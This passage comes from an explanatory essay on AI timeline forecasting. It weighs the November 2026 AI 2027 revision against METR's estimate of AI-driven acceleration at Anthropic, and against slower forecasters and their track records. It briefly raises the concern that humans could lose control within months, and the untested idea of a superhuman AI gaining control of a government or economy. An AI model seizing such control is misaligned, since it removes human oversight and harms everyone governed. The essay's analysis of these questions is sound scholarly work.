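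The August medians came with a lot of uncertainty. Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. Kokotajlo's interval was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029 and an interval that ended in 2050.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved by about two years in the eight months before August. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, even when it moves back and forth. But this one could easily move by another year, and anyone making plans should allow for that.

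### The November 2026 revision

The biggest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial, deliberate slowdown in AI development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote the update quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

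METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

To compare this with AI 2027, the authors reproduced the scenario's trends in their own model, where the overall speed-up reached 1.7 around April 2027, so they say that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. A simpler comparison suggests that reality is roughly on schedule. In AI 2027, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 3 in January 2027. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall speed doubles by January 2027, so it must pass 1.7 in late 2026. The authors' date is probably later because a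 better algorithm improves a lab's models only after the lab has trained one with it. The five-month lead therefore depends on how they model that delay.

METR's estimate of 1.7 is also hard to reconcile with some of the research models described earlier. If software used to account for half of progress, the estimate implies that AI has made software improve about 2.4 times as fast. With the labour exponent of 0.25 from Kwa's range, researchers would have to be 33 times as productive to achieve this with the same chips, but Anthropic's employees claimed only a factor of 12. METR's estimate fits if the employees are right and the exponent is about 0.35. Otherwise, the estimate is too high, or AI is helping in a way that the formula leaves out, such as by improving the choice of experiments.

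Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
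| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027, if software progress alone can keep accelerating |
| Extending employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and all of them come from forecasters who talk to each other. The first method also treats the 1.7 as certain, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's share would have raised the speed to only 1.24. The model gave the observation less than a 4% chance, but the observation is uncertain, so either may be wrong. The authors looked for what had gone wrong in their model and reached no firm conclusion.

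The 1.7 also inherits the problem with METR's 80% figure, which rests largely on material that Anthropic redacted.

### Reactions

Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry", and Lifland worried that people might lose control of the future within 3 to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that such warnings had become much more urgent within a few weeks, but that most people in the AI safety community still thought extreme risks were probably a few years away. The magazine calls this community a small world, so its members' shared alarm isn't independent evidence. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that METR's report left out too much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

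Mowshowitz thought the revision went in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warned against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 and against plans that assume they won't. He also asked why people had needed METR's report when OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar pace for months. One answer is that the labs, unlike METR, have commercial reasons to make such claims.

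The report surprised careful forecasters who weren't known for conservative predictions about AI. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a fairly large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. If METR is right, the trend has broken, though researchers describe many small gains from AI assistance and no single breakthrough.

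The best evidence against the revision comes from the labs' records of everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the time horizons predicted in AI 2027 with the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed for researchers. At 80% success, the actual horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario had predicted, so the gap widened. Naam calls some of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate" and attributes the errors in the others to a lack of real-world data.

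Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable records, while the authors' evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. Anthropic may really be accelerating more than its rivals. Or its agents may fail as often as its rivals' agents on ordinary tasks but still help its researchers progress much faster. Records from Anthropic like those OpenAI has published would help distinguish between these possibilities.

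### Slower forecasters

Many other forecasters expect automation to take much longer. FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to AI 2027's timelines forecast, predicted that the superhuman coder would take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected. In October 2025 it still expected a slower timeline, citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought the main obstacle for coding agents was getting them to work. In February 2026, Kwa's simpler model for METR forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

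The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest organised comparison, surveying AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

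Those dates are more than 20 years later than the ones in the November update, but the questions differ. The institute's definition of AGI requires outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much closer to automating all white-collar work than to automating AI research. Its question also depends on a panel agreeing that the milestone has passed. The panellists may have allowed for regulation or war, while AI 2027 assumes that nobody slows development down. These differences could explain several years of the gap, but probably not two decades.

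The panels' record on AI is poor. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

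Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, something they expected in six months took 6 to 18 months, so progress ran at between a third and all of the pace they predicted. The 75% for AI 2027 falls within that range.

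The panels are still worth consulting despite these errors. Most of the questions they got wrong concerned benchmarks, and a model can do extremely well on a benchmark while failing at ordinary work, as Naam's data show. The institute checked the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament and found no clear relation between a person's accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. Better short-term forecasters may therefore not be better at forecasting the effects of superintelligence.

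### How much of the chain events have tested

Most of the successful predictions concern the first two steps of the forecast: AI does more of a lab's research, and the lab's models then improve faster. Evidence from late 2026 supports both, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The prediction of a third step, a widening lead, has been less accurate so far, because the leading American labs are closer together than AI 2027 predicted. This doesn't refute the scenario's later claims, since OpenBrain makes most of its gains in 2027, but a narrow lead makes it harder for one company to dominate the others.

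Nobody has tested the steps that follow full automation of research. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, AI multiplies the speed of software progress by up to 2,000, which takes 11 doublings. METR's main estimate implies a speed-up of 2.4, a little over one doubling. Forecasters extrapolate the rest from surveys, comparisons between people, and models whose assumptions they can't yet check. There is even less evidence about how an AI much better than people would gain control of a government or an economy.

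The November forecast will be easier to check than most because its date is close. However, it assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown", and Anthropic and OpenAI have already postponed or paused some of their training. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the forecasters could reasonably attribute the delay to such measures, and critics could reasonably call this an excuse. The test would be fairer if the forecasters said now how long a slowdown would have to be to count as substantial.

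Even if an AI fully automated research in 2027, that would not confirm the later part of the takeoff forecast, which puts superintelligence about nine months after the superhuman AI researcher. If a lab ran such a system at full speed for two years and still hadn't built a superintelligence, that would be strong evidence that the forecast's estimates of how long the research would take humans alone were too low, or that its estimates of how much AI would speed up the work were too high.
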